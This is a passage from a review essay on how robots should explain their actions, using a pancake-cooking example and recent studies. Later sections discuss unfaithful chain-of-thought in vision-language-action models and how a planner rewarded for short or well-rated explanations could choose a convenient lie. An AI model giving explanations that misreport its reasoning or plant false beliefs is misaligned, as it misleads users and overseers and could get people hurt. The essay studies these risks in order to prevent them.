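Every remark takes some of the listener's attention. *Timing the Message* (2025) points out that earlier planning methods treat communication as instantaneous, although talking can delay an urgent response. In the fast-paced joint task of *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication* (2023), teams performed worse when the robot announced its intentions (p = 0.037). This was mainly due to announcements from unskilled robots, while those from skilled robots made little difference.

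How much a robot should say also depends on the listener. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) cites a study of robots in narrow hallways, in which novices wanted explicit instructions, such as to keep walking, while experienced users preferred that the robot say only that it would move aside.

A survey by Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, supports having robots explain only the actions that surprise people. Thirty-three people read about a kitchen robot doing something unexpected, such as going to the dishwasher when they had asked it to clear the table. The odds that they wanted an explanation rose by a factor of 3.30 with each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale.

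People who had given the robot its task gave the highest usefulness rating, 4.38 out of 5, to explanations that named the circumstance behind the action, such as the dishwasher being closed. Adding an unnecessary action lowered the rating to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88. Explanations that named only the action or the overall goal scored below 1.6. Naming the goal was very informative in the warehouse, but these people already knew it. In preliminary results from *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, short explanations of unexpected actions also scored almost as well as detailed ones.

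Wang and colleagues turn their finding into a simple rule. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the person expects next. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the robot explains that action and adds it to the set so that it won't explain the same thing twice.

They have not tested the rule with people, and it has two problems in the pancake kitchen. It compares each action with the previous one, so it never checks the first action in a plan, which is where the eggs surprised the person. A designer could fix this by treating the person's request for pancakes as the previous action. The rule also doesn't account for constraints. Across the 30 feasible orders, 19 different pairs of actions can occur one after the other, and a robot that began with empty sets and varied its order could end up explaining each pair separately, even though "Those three can go in any order"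 would cover most of them.

A better rule should also take account of how recently the robot last spoke. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) does this for questions. The cost of interrupting is high just after the robot has asked something, then falls steadily to a minimum, and the robot asks only if its uncertainty about the person's goal outweighs that cost. The same idea works for explanations. Let p be the probability that the person lacks a fact, s the cost of surprising them, and c(t) the cost of interrupting t minutes after the robot's last remark. The robot can then proceed as follows:

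1. If someone could get hurt, give the warning immediately.
2. If the person asks a question, answer it.
3. Otherwise, speak before an action only if p × s is greater than c(t).
4. After explaining a fact, lower p. Repeat the fact only if the person seems to have missed it.

With the earlier figures, a surprise cost of 4 and a probability of 0.60 that the person holds the flour rule, the product is 2.4. If c(t) starts at 3 and falls to 1 over ten minutes, the robot should wait three minutes after its last remark before it explains about the eggs. Meanwhile, it can add the sugar or heat the pan without surprising anyone. If the probability is 0.20, the product is 0.8, which is below the lowest cost of interrupting, so the robot should add the eggs without explaining.

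How much to lower p after an explanation depends on whether the person heard and understood it. Under the rule from the kitchen survey, one explanation is enough, which is reasonable if the person looked up and nodded. If they were on the phone while the whisk was running, p should barely change.

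## Testing whether the person understood and whether the explanation was true

A nod is good evidence that the person heard the robot. It is weak evidence that they could now take over the cooking, and no evidence at all that the explanation was true. Researchers often treat these as one question, but there are three:

- Can the person now predict the robot and judge what it could do?
- Do they feel that they understand it?
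- Does the explanation match what produced the robot's behaviour? This match is called fidelity.

Suppose the robot in the opening scene answers "why?" with "Eggs mix better if they go in first," although M_R contains nothing about how well eggs mix and the planner's choice was arbitrary. The answer sounds sensible, so the person feels they understand. If the planner returns the same plan every week, they also predict next Sunday's first step correctly. The explanation passes the first two tests and fails the third, but nobody finds out until one morning when the eggs are still in the fridge and the robot starts with the sugar.

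| What the robot says | Can the person predict the first step? | Do they feel they understand? | Does it match M_R? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eggs mix better if they go in first" | Yes, while the plan stays the same | Yes | No |
| "Those three can go in any order" | Not reliably | Probably | Yes |
| A printout of every plan the planner compared | Probably not | No | Yes |

In the second row, the false explanation scores higher than the true one on a simple prediction test, so the choice of test matters a great deal.

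### Measuring what the person can do

The most familiar test is forward simulation, in which people predict what the system will do. The warehouse study used it for goals, where it works well because the robot has only one goal at a time. It works badly for steps that can happen in any order. If the robot picks at random from the 30 feasible orders, each ingredient comes first in eight of them and the pan in six, so even someone who understands the recipe perfectly would guess the first step correctly at most 27% of the time. (The kitchen figures in this section are the author's own arithmetic.) A better question is "Which of these could come first?" Someone who understands will tick four actions, but someone with the flour rule will leave out the eggs.

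Another test is to show people complete orders and ask which would work. No trial described so far did this, so the details here are a proposal. The tester has to choose the orders carefully, because 690 of the 720 ways to arrange the six actions fail. On a random selection, someone who answered "no" to everything would be right 96% of the time, and someone with the flour rule would score 98%.

The useful orders to test are those on which M_R and a mistaken person disagree. For example, a person with the flour rule rejects "eggs, flour, sugar, whisk, heat, pour", although it works, and a person who doesn't know about the hot pan accepts "flour, sugar, eggs, whisk, pour, heat", although it fails. The tester should count wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted orders separately, because a total score wouldn't show which belief is mistaken.

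A person working beside a robot also has to know when to stop it. The tester can check this by having the robot lift the bowl over a cold pan, with water in place of batter. The right time to step in is after the person can see what is about to happen and before the robot starts to pour. Someone who stops the robot as it reaches for the eggs probably still believes the flour rule. Someone who lets it pour either doesn't know about the hot pan or wasn't looking, so the tester has to ask what they noticed.

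### Feeling sure and being right

Self-rated understanding is much easier to collect than any of these measures. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could replace them. For five weeks, a wheeled robot patrolled the rooms of a rehabilitation unit for mostly elderly patients. It sent an alert to the nursing staff's phones when it found someone on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. On some alerts, staff could press a button to get a further explanation.

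Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants completed 105 questionnaires. Each questionnaire had six multiple-choice questions about the robot, such as what it does after finding a closed door. After each answer, participants rated how sure they were. The researchers converted both measures to a scale from 0 to 1. With five options per question, guessing would score 0.20 on average.

They also separated what a participant could have learned from what they could not. A person who had never asked for the relevant explanation, for example, had no way to find out how the robot detects a closed door. (It looks for a path into the room and finds none.) Nineteen people answered the questions just before and just after an introductory tutorial:

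| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, topics in the tutorial | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Confidence, topics in the tutorial | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct answers, other topics | 0.24 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Confidence, other topics | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The tutorial made people more confident about things it hadn't covered. People who had spent longer logged in to the robot's app were also more confident, even about things they could not have learned (r = 0.30), and were less accurate on those topics (r = −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues think people guessed how the robot worked from intuition and nothing corrected them. Comparisons between people in their first week alongside the robot and those with at least a month mostly showed the same pattern, but none was significant.

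The setting is a strength, since few studies follow a working robot for so long, but the measurements are weaker. The two questions on tutorial topics are nearly identical, both asking what happens after someone presses the "I handle it" button, so the gain in accuracy mostly concerns one fact. The correlations use 67 questionnaires from at most 31 people, and treating repeated answers as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The before-and-after comparison doesn't have that problem, and it is enough to show that confidence can rise without accuracy.

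In the kitchen, a person who has just heard a good explanation about the eggs may also feel more confident about the hob, which the robot never mentioned. A test should therefore include a question that the explanation doesn't answer, and the person's confidence on that question shouldn't change.

Trust needs a similar comparison. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, treat trust as an expectation that a robot is reliable, competent, sincere or ethical. An expectation can be too high, so Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, aim for justified trust rather than more trust. If the robot makes eight breakfasts out of ten without help, a person who expects ten will leave the room when they shouldn't, and a person who expects five will supervise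 it needlessly. The tester can ask how many out of ten the person expects and compare the answer with the robot's record, which isn't possible with a trust rating from 1 to 7.

Ratings can also miss large differences in a robot's behaviour. In Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots*, 98 people solved a task with a robot that either corrected their false beliefs or went along with their wrong instructions. The researchers expected people to trust the robot more when it corrected them, but ratings of trust, warmth and competence did not differ between the groups.

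### Checking reasons against the plan

None of these measures can detect a convincing false explanation. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) scored eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction on seven criteria for explainable AI. All eight involved people, but none addressed fidelity, so a reader can't tell whether the robots' explanations reflected their actual reasoning.

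The scoring is crude. A study gets credit for stable explanations if it had at least 100 participants, but a large sample doesn't test whether an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Verma and colleagues did test this, using altered questions, but got no credit for stability. The rule for fidelity is more sensible, because credit depends on whether the study examined the model's internal reasoning. Eight studies are too few to characterise the whole field, but the gap they share is serious.

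Bauer and colleagues propose putting theory of mind inside explainable AI. Technical methods would establish what the robot computed, and the model of the user would help present it. They suggest trying this with behaviour trees, which lay out a robot's decision rules as a branching diagram, or with explainable versions of reinforcement learning. They haven't built such a system. Model reconciliation already works in roughly this way, since it takes its facts from M_R and uses M̂_H to choose among them.

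With a planner, fidelity is fairly easy to check:

1. **Look for the stated reason in M_R.** "Eggs mix better if they go in first" fails here.
2. **Remove the reason and plan again.** If pouring no longer requires a hot pan, the best plan has five actions and no heating. The requirement therefore did make the robot heat the pan.
3. **If the robot says it had a free choice, force the alternatives.** All six orders of flour, sugar and eggs give a plan with a cost of 6, so "any order" is right.

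The second step can miss a real reason. If the robot has two reasons for heating the pan and either would be enough, it will still heat the pan when one is removed, so the tester has to remove both.

An explanation can also be faithful to the robot's reasoning but wrong about the kitchen. When the robot with the failed heat sensor says that the pan is cold, it reports its reasoning accurately, so it would pass a fidelity check. Someone would have to measure the pan's temperature with a thermometer to find the mistake.

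### Robots that write out their reasons

Many newer robots have no list of preconditions to look up. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Some versions first write a chain of thought, a short text about what the robot sees and intends to do. The physical outcome of the robot's actions may not match this written plan, so the text is not always a true explanation, even though it looks like one. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls this mismatch the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

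In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Whenever the model's text stated an intention to grasp or release something, they measured the gripper over the next ten movement steps. The fingers moved as stated 9.0% of the time and the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, they moved by no more than 2 mm. Some of those cases may not be mismatches, because the gripper may already have been closed or the grasp may have been due later, but it's harder to excuse the gripper closing after a stated intention to release.

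The researchers then replaced the text and had the model attempt the same 100 tasks each time:

| Text the model acted on | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Reasoning with the intended action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of the differences from the model's own reasoning was significant, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points. The text had some influence, because the gripper commands changed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited steps, but these changes were not clearly related to the text's content.

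*Fast ECoT* (2025) proposes measuring faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, making the model act, and comparing that action with the one it takes after the full text. A big difference counts as a sign of faithfulness. But DeepThinkVLA's gripper commands changed even when the text was gibberish. This is a problem for the measure because it shows that an action can depend on the words without following their meaning.

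*DeepThinkVLA* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, had warned that written reasoning can be "decorative", and that training on examples of reasoning can't by itself guarantee that the text influences the action. The developers added reinforcement learning to strengthen the link, but evidence from Karnik and colleagues suggests this wasn't enough.

Other models do respond to their own text. The same researchers tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene it was about to turn left on a yellow arrow because it had written about the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers replaced this with text about the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop. They also built a program that steers the model's reasoning towards correct statements while it writes. With the program, another AI model judged 90.0% of the reasoning correct, up from 75.9%, and the collision rate in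 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. Across all 888 drives, the change in collisions wasn't significant. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) likewise reports that written reasoning strongly influences a decision when the model has to produce it before acting, although the reasoning can also make stronger models perform worse.

Text that improves driving may still misreport how the model chose its action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call text functional reasoning if it improves driving and faithful reasoning if it reports that choice accurately. They trained a program called Pinocchio to check whether each step is consistent with the one before, from the camera image to the description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the car's path. When they used its verdicts to train a driving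 model, 61.4% of the model's outputs on German roads were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a version trained only on the accuracy of its path. The car's path became slightly less accurate.

Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could compute its action some other way and write a matching justification alongside it. They therefore edited hazards, such as a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes and checked whether the reasoning and the path both changed in response. Both did in 7.6% of scenes (about five) for their model and 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is too small to mean much, and both scores are very low. None of the models had been trained on AI-edited images, which may explain some of the failures.

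A kitchen robot of this kind might write, "The pan is cold, so I'll heat it." The tester can change the sentence to "The pan is hot" but not the camera image. If the robot heats the pan anyway, the sentence probably didn't cause the action, but it might still describe the evidence that did, because the robot can see the pan. So the tester also has to start with a hot pan and check that the sentence and the action change together. A robot that fails both tests shouldn't present its text as a reason. A better design would let a planner choose the steps, use the neural network only for the movements, and explain the steps from the plan.

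### Crediting the robot with too much insight

The tests so far have measured what the person believes about the recipe and the robot's actions. People also form beliefs about what the robot knows about them. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, argue that people expect robots to have second-order beliefs, but that most robots have none.

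Their evidence comes from an online experiment with 155 people. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, keeping track of a ball under one of two cups. A person deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball. Nineteen per cent of participants predicted that Pepper would still find it. The researchers take this as a sign that these participants implicitly assumed the robot knew the person was trying to trick it.

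According to Thellman and de Graaf, those participants were also less willing than others to accept unfair offers from a virtual version of the robot in a later game. But when the researchers asked directly about the robot's ability to reason about other minds, their answers were no different from other people's. By contrast, seeing Pepper find the ball changed what people said about the robot but not how they played.

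The 19% figure warrants some caution. A participant could expect Pepper to find the ball because they thought it had another camera, or because there were only two cups. The later difference in play makes the researchers' interpretation more plausible, but four out of five participants didn't show the effect.

Asking people directly whether robots have minds would probably not reveal this expectation. In a pilot study of 66 people by Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026, *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*), 71% said that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 24% didn't know, and three people said that robots have them. Someone can sincerely say that robots lack thoughts and still rely on the robot to notice that they are tired.

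An explanation that sounds considerate could make this worse. A robot might say, "I know you were expecting the flour first, and I didn't mean to worry you," when all it has is one entry in M̂_H about flour and eggs. A person who said that would have been paying attention and noticed the worry, and would surely also notice a hand near a hot pan. When people see a robot do something advanced, they assume that it has the simpler abilities a human would need first. Malle and colleagues call these assumptions expanded inferences, and their examples include a robot that can tutor a child but can't recognise that the child is choking.

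The risk grows with the quality of the explanation. A robot that is right about the flour will seem to know the person well, and they may stop telling it things. No study described here has tested whether considerate wording has this effect, but the risk is easy to avoid. The robot can say "Those three can go in any order", which corrects the same mistake without claiming any insight into the listener. Where safety depends on it, the robot should also state its limits, for example "I can't tell if your hand is near the pan." Malle and colleagues doubt that information in a manual would overcome people's intuitions, but think a robot can correct expectations by saying at the time that it can't do something.

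### When a false belief would be cheaper

A robot that estimates what someone believes and searches for the shortest statement that will make its plan look right to them has most of what it needs to mislead them. In model reconciliation, the only obstacle to this is the requirement that every correction agree with M_R, the robot's own model.

Suppose the person believes the flour rule and also thinks the pan is hot. An honest explanation needs two facts. If explanations didn't have to be true, one sentence would be enough: "This recipe only works with these six steps in this order." A planner that penalizes every sentence equally selects the lie because it is shorter. The person is no longer surprised, predicts the robot correctly, and rates their understanding highly. But they now believe that the pan stays cold until the whisking is over, which could get them burned.

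If a designer trains a robot to raise people's ratings of its explanations, and people rate pleasant falsehoods higher, the robot will learn to produce them, even if nobody intends it to.

Robots still have good reason to leave things out. Mazzola and colleagues warn that a robot that reveals too much can overwhelm people, and every method in the earlier sections shortens the explanation in some way. Some people would also allow lies that help the listener. Malle and colleagues mention robots that calm people with dementia, but say the risks of such deception, including the precedent it sets, must be carefully managed.

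The public seems to draw a similar line. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports a survey of nearly 500 people about three kinds of robot deception. Participants disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed, and were more favourable to a robot that lied to spare a patient emotional pain. Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, writes that people may accept lies about the outside world if they spare someone pain, but don't accept lies about the robot's own capabilities.

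These respondents were judging stories about other people, and might feel differently about a lie told to them. More importantly, a person who catches the robot in one convenient lie has a reason to doubt it when it says the pan is hot. The pancake robot's lie would save a few seconds of talking but wouldn't spare anyone pain, so the case for allowing it is very weak.

A truth requirement can allow simplification and still exclude deception:

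| What the robot does | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Says "the pan isn't hot enough yet" without giving the temperature | Yes | The missing detail wouldn't change what the person does |
| Doesn't mention that there is no milk | Yes | The recipe doesn't use milk |
| Says "eggs have to go in first" | No | M_R has no such constraint |
| Answers "Do eggs have to go in first?" with "I always start with them" | No | Even if true, it invites a false belief |
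| Says "I could see you were worried" | Only if it had estimated this from what it saw | It claims an insight the robot may not have |

The fourth row shows why checking sentences against M_R isn't enough. The robot should also use M̂_H to predict what the person will infer, and reject an explanation if any belief it would add conflicts with M_R. This check uses the second-order model to guard against deception, but it can't detect inferences that M̂_H fails to predict, or misleading impressions that come from the robot's body, such as eyes that follow a speaker whose words the robot doesn't understand.

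The robot also shouldn't leave out a fact to save time or avoid an objection if knowing it would change what the person does. For example, a robot that knows the baby is asleep should mention that its plan starts with ten minutes of noisy whisking, even if the plan looks good without that detail.

### A test for the pancake robot

The following protocol tests one explanation, "Those three can go in any order." It needs participants who believe the flour rule, so the first step also selects them.

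1. **Before the robot starts**, show each participant eight orders, four of which work. Ask which ones would work and how sure they are of each answer. Include one question about the hob that the explanation won't cover.
2. **Assign participants at random to three groups.** All of them watch the robot start with the eggs. One group hears nothing, one hears "Those three can go in any order", and one hears an equally true sentence that doesn't address their mistake, such as "The pan has to be hot before I pour." The third group shows whether choosing the fact with M̂_H makes a difference, or whether any true remark would do.
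3. **Ask again**, with eight new orders and the same question about the hob. Ask which steps could come next as well.
4. **Run the robot three more times**, twice in unfamiliar orders that work and once with water and a cold pan that it is about to pour into. Record when people stop it, including when they shouldn't.
5. **Ask how many breakfasts out of ten** the robot would finish without help, and compare the answers with its record. Also ask whether it would notice a hand near the pan.
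6. **Check fidelity without any participants.** Force each of the six ingredient orders in the planner and confirm that all six plans are valid and cost the same. If a language model words the explanation, compare every sentence it produces with M_R.
7. **Repeat step 3 a week later**, since people may go back to the recipe they grew up with.

The designer should report these results separately, because in an average, high confidence could offset a false explanation. The explanation works if it passes the fidelity check and the second group wrongly rejects fewer orders than the other two groups without accepting more bad ones. If that group has also become more confident about the hob but not more accurate, the robot needs to add a sentence about the hob before anyone cooks beside it.
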